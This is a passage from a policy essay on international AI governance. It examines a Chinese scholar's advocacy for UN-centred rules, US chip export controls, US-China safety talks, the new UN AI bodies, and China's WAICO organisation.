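American limits on chip sales affect all of this. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The best chip China can buy, under licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200. AsiaOne reports that Bessent saw few Chinese orders for it as the country tries to build its own chips.

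The United States sees a lead in AI as a form of safety. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China sees the controls as an attempt to hold back its development, a complaint it already made in its 2023 initiative. Xi put this mildly at the White House, where he said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

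Export controls don't rule out an agreement. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War but still signed arms treaties. However, the controls make compliance with an AI agreement harder to check. Chips are among the few parts of an AI programme that inspectors could count, and Renshaw and Hunnicutt mention reports that Nvidia chips have been reaching China through Southeast Asia. A company that acquired chips in breach of American rules would be reluctant to declare them to an American inspector.

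Chinese officials may also suspect that safety talks are a way to gather intelligence, and some Americans recommend such talks partly for that reason. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argue that the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Cai says China would accept mutual exchanges on testing and incidents, but not a passive role in review systems "defined unilaterally by the US".

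Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She recommends narrow projects where both countries clearly share a risk, such as comparing safety tests, rehearsing emergencies and agreeing on terms. She argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that such cooperation should exist alongside competition. This approach is more modest than nuclear arms control and more plausible for now, because a country can compare testing methods without revealing its best model or trusting the other side's promises.

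### Liang's part in unofficial talks

Liang does not appear to have commented publicly on the Geneva talks or on those of 2026, and his known role in unofficial diplomacy is small. On 9 July 2025 he led an I-AIIG delegation to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict mediation organisation in Geneva. I-AIIG (2025) reports that the two sides discussed AI safety, standards and inclusive governance, and agreed that sustained dialogue is needed. Liang told his hosts that universities, "especially in China", can contribute to the global governance of science and technology. I-AIIG doesn't mention the United States in its account, so the visit isn't evidence that he takes part in Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts and former officials) with Americans.

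Tsinghua does have such a channel. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) describes a Track II dialogue on AI that the centre has run with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. It is not clear whether Liang has ever taken part.

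## What does Liang want from the United Nations, and what would developing countries gain?

Liang wants every member of the United Nations to help make the rules on AI. Talks between Washington and Beijing leave out 191 of them. In February 2025 Liang wrote that China advocates an open platform for global dialogue and an inclusive governance mechanism, both within the UN framework, with "fair participation among countries".

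Liang's support for the UN follows from his complaint about exclusive circles. A summit host chooses its guests, but almost every state already belongs to the UN. In *人工智能全球治理新的里程碑* ("A New Milestone in Global AI Governance"), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, Mao Li (2026) claims that as of 2025, discussions of AI governance almost entirely excluded 118 countries, most of them in the Global South. Mao doesn't name a source for the figure. The New Delhi summit has since drawn in more governments, but no other forum has nearly as many members as the UN.

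A seat is of limited use to a government without experts. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese researcher who took part in the UN's advisory body on AI, argues that "formal participation alone cannot produce a fair dialogue" when countries' abilities differ widely (Ndiaye, 2026, *Meaningful participation requires building AI capacity first*). Liang seems to agree, since he praises China's support for UN capacity-building.

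He is vaguer about the UN's powers, and doesn't say in his article whether a UN body should inspect laboratories, license models or punish rule-breakers. Chinese officials call the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. Two Fudan University scholars, Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), try to define that term in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程* ("The Global AI Governance Process with the UN as the 'Main Channel'"). In their reading, the UN would connect scattered forums and align their rules, but would not have exclusive control or strong powers to compel compliance. If Liang means the same thing, he wants the UN to act as a convenor rather than a regulator.

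### What the UN has set up

Liang soon got much of the platform he asked for. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

| Body or decision | Date | Membership or support | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level Advisory Body on AI | October 2023 | 39 people from 33 countries | Recommendations only |
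| Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building | July 2024 | More than 140 co-sponsors; consensus | Not binding |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Created August 2025 | 40 experts | Assesses evidence; sets no rules |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First met July 2026 | Open to all UN members | Discussion; binds nobody |

The July 2024 resolution is the best evidence that Liang's method can work. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) describes four rounds of consultations before the vote. Governments called for help for developing countries and for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. That phrase echoes China's complaint about American chip controls, yet the United States didn't block the consensus. It had led the Assembly's first AI resolution that March. But both resolutions were easy to accept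 because neither was binding.

The advisory body recommended a capacity-building network and a global AI fund in its final report of September 2024. The UN has since launched the network in Geneva. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN under-secretary-general who works on digital technology, argues that people should not judge the network by comparing its funding with the much larger sums invested in AI (Gill, 2026, *AI capacity building should put people and dignity first*). Private investors put about $345 billion into AI in 2025, including $286 billion in the United States, according to Stanford figures cited by Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang (2026) in *分化的南方* ("The Divided South").

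Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI. Liang lists autonomous weapons among AI's main dangers, so the new UN bodies leave out one of the problems he wants governments to solve. The Assembly passed a separate resolution on military AI in December 2024, but Jiang and Jiang worry that consensus on the easier, civilian questions could limit the UN to the minimum that every country will accept.

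### Is the UN too slow, and can it work without Washington?

Almost three years passed between the creation of the advisory body and the first Global Dialogue. At the pace the UN panel estimates, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle would have doubled roughly five to eight times in that time.

Jiang and Jiang also find that UN agencies have overlapping duties and govern AI mostly through guidelines that governments may ignore. One UN survey counted 729 AI projects across 53 UN bodies. Cai and Guan add that much of the detailed work on technical standards takes place in specialist bodies, where developing countries have few experts. These countries therefore have the strongest voice in forums whose decisions have the least force.

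The UN's defenders can point out that non-binding rules sometimes shape national law and policy. Jiang and Jiang report that Colombia's Constitutional Court cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in a ruling on judges' use of generative AI. Nearly 100 countries have completed, begun or planned UNESCO's assessment of their readiness for AI, and some have used the results in national strategies. The UN can also write binding law, as it did with its 2024 convention on cybercrime. None of this would stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model soon, but it does help countries that would otherwise have to draft their rules from scratch.

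American opposition is a more serious problem. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has told the Security Council that the United States rejects centralised international control of AI. Liang can reply that the UN can train officials and share weather models without American help. But the UN cannot limit the most powerful systems without that help, because American companies build many of them. Without American cooperation, the UN can do much more to advance Liang's development goals than to prevent the uncontrollable AI he fears.

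### "The greatest insecurity"

Liang connects those two concerns by calling failure to develop "the greatest insecurity", which is why, he writes, China supports UN capacity-building.

Liang's explicit argument concerns poor countries' exposure to disruption. In July 2026, the head of a digital economy academy in Singapore gave Xinhua another argument, this one about everyone else's safety. It holds that global AI safety has a firmer foundation only if more countries can both develop and govern the technology. For example, a ministry that cannot test an AI system won't know whether a hospital should use it, and police who cannot trace an AI-assisted fraud leave victims unprotected abroad as well as at home.

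Both arguments are sound, but neither shows that underdevelopment is the greatest danger. The catastrophe Liang fears if AI outpaces regulation would hurt poor countries too. Calling underdevelopment the greatest danger is also politically convenient for Beijing. If lacking AI is the greatest danger, then American export controls endanger the world, and a government that puts growth ahead of precaution can say it is acting for safety.

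Wider access can spread risk, but how much depends on the kind of access. A flood-warning system is unlikely to help a criminal, and a regulator who learns to test models makes everyone a little safer. A powerful model that anyone can download is riskier because its maker cannot recall it. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more sharing in open-source development and, in the same speech, for stronger systems to prevent malicious use. He didn't explain which should take priority when they conflict.

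Liang's April 2026 statement that open models require stronger governance capacities is a better guide, but countries often develop those capacities late. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports that his institute's draft World AI Capacity Index, which draws on data from 92 countries, finds AI development outpacing governance in many of them. The main danger here is misuse. Loss of control is more likely to begin in a leading laboratory than in a Zambian clinic running a small model. It would make sense to share training, testing tools and modest systems freely, and to be much slower to share models that could help someone mount a serious attack.

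### The five priorities

Premier Li Qiang announced the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative in New York on 23 September 2025. "AI+" is Beijing's term for using AI across the economy and society. In *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (China Daily, 2025), Liang sets out five priorities and says the initiative fits the UN's 2030 development agenda and its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology.

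Liang begins with public well-being, where he expects AI in education and healthcare to narrow the digital divide and reduce inequality. That will be hard where people are offline. Cai and Guan cite UN figures showing that about 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 93% in rich ones. Mazu, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather, may be more useful there, since a warning can reach a village by radio. Xi promised on 17 July 2026 to promote its use in 30 countries, and three days later Mao wrote that more than 40 were already using it. Xi and Mao may have been counting different things, but an independent count would help.

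On technological progress, Liang says advanced generative models "should remain a shared resource". Chinese companies do much of this sharing, and developing countries gain from it. But Cai and Guan warn that a model that is free to download still costs money to run, since it needs chips and engineers. By their figures, Africa has 260 data centres, fewer than 6% of the American total. Most "open-source" models also come without their training data, so a government can adapt one but will struggle to audit it.

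Liang bases his case for industrial use on past industrial revolutions, which he says succeeded through the wide adoption of new technology as well as its invention. By this reasoning, a country could benefit greatly from AI without building a leading model. He offers China's experience as a reference, and in July 2026 he presented an I-AIIG research series on Chinese uses of AI in education, finance, government services and transport.

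He also wants AI to respect different languages and traditions, because many systems are trained mainly on English. The imbalance is real, but correcting it would take years of work on local-language data, and Liang doesn't say who should fund it. There is also no obvious reason why a Chinese model would serve Hausa speakers better than an American one. Governments could also use the phrase "cultural contexts" to justify censorship, as they could the 2023 initiative's language on social order.

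The last priority is talent, which Liang calls "the decisive factor in AI advancement". China has run several training workshops since issuing its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan in September 2024. China Daily reported that the second, at Tsinghua in May 2025, brought 37 representatives from 35 developing countries to Beijing for six days. Xi has since promised 5,000 training places over five years. That would be enough to strengthen a small regulator in each country but not to staff an industry, since an even split among about 130 developing countries would give each roughly eight places a year.

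None of the five priorities is about testing models or preventing misuse, although Liang does say that AI should be used safely. The omission is surprising because he recommends the programme and fears uncontrollable AI. But the priorities are the government's, and he was explaining them to a state newspaper.

### WAICO, the organisation outside the UN

Liang defends a system centred on the UN, but China has founded an AI organisation, WAICO, that operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). China's official account of the July 2026 signing describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

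SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, summarises WAICO's founding agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Under the agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO's priorities are capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and helping the UN play "a better role".

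Eight countries soon joined the 29 founders, bringing the total to 37: 16 in Asia (where SESEC counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Ten of the founders were African, which weakens the complaint that few African countries signed. The absence of India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates is more telling. Cai and Guan group these three with Brazil as the developing countries most able to shape rules of their own, and only Brazil joined. Thailand isn't on the list either, although its prime minister praised the organisation at the Shanghai conference.

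Liang does not appear to have given a public view of WAICO. Two days after the signing, he moderated a panel at I-AIIG's forum in Shanghai on how China can contribute to global AI governance. All five panellists came from Chinese universities and companies, and I-AIIG's account doesn't record his opinion of WAICO. His colleagues have said more about the year's changes, though their views can't be taken as his. Xue Lan wrote in October that global AI governance had moved in 2026 from forming a consensus to building institutions (*人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, 2026), and Xiao Qian hosted a CISS podcast on the gaps WAICO might fill.

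Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said in September 2025 that China looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between WAICO and the Global Dialogue (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO signing and called the organization a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy but didn't make it part of the UN.

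WAICO could serve the UN system if it keeps to training and practical projects, for which the UN has little money. But its aims also include "global governance", and members that agreed on standards in Shanghai could arrive in Geneva as a bloc. WAICO also differs somewhat from what Liang advocated, a mechanism *within* the UN framework. Beijing may have concluded that a UN institution would take too long or that Washington would block it. That reasoning is understandable, but Western governments can use it to justify working in smaller groups too.

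### Dependence, and a divided South

WAICO's role in matching supply with demand raises a commercial worry, since many of the suppliers will presumably be Chinese. SESEC compares the organisation to China's Belt and Road programme and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative to Western AI* (2026) describes WAICO as a tool for uniting the Global South around China's vision. Ukraine is not neutral, as Russia is a founding member of WAICO, but Cai and Guan, writing in Shanghai, also list technological dependence among the risks of Chinese support. They recommend contracts that prevent any foreign supplier from locking a country in.

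The reply is that these countries already depend on foreign technology. Microsoft is expanding its cloud services in South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia, and Google has an AI research centre in Ghana. A Chinese alternative gives a government something to bargain with, and a downloaded model with a permissive licence keeps working even if its maker stops supporting it. Cai and Guan find that many countries already mix European data rules, American cloud services and Chinese infrastructure. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Islamabad writing in Asia Times (2026), thinks China's offer is worth engaging with, but wants to see the promised training and cooperation centres before giving Beijing credit.

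Liang usually speaks of the Global South as if its members all wanted the same thing. Cai and Guan doubt that it can act as a single bloc. The stronger countries want competitive industries and influence over standards, while most African states put farming, health and education first. Many Pacific and Caribbean islands have so few specialists that they borrow rules from the European Union or UNESCO. A UN vote gives all of these countries a say, but their interests still differ. Cai and Guan expect looser cooperation on particular needs, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. The kind of UN Liang wants could help with that even if its members never agree on a general set of rules.
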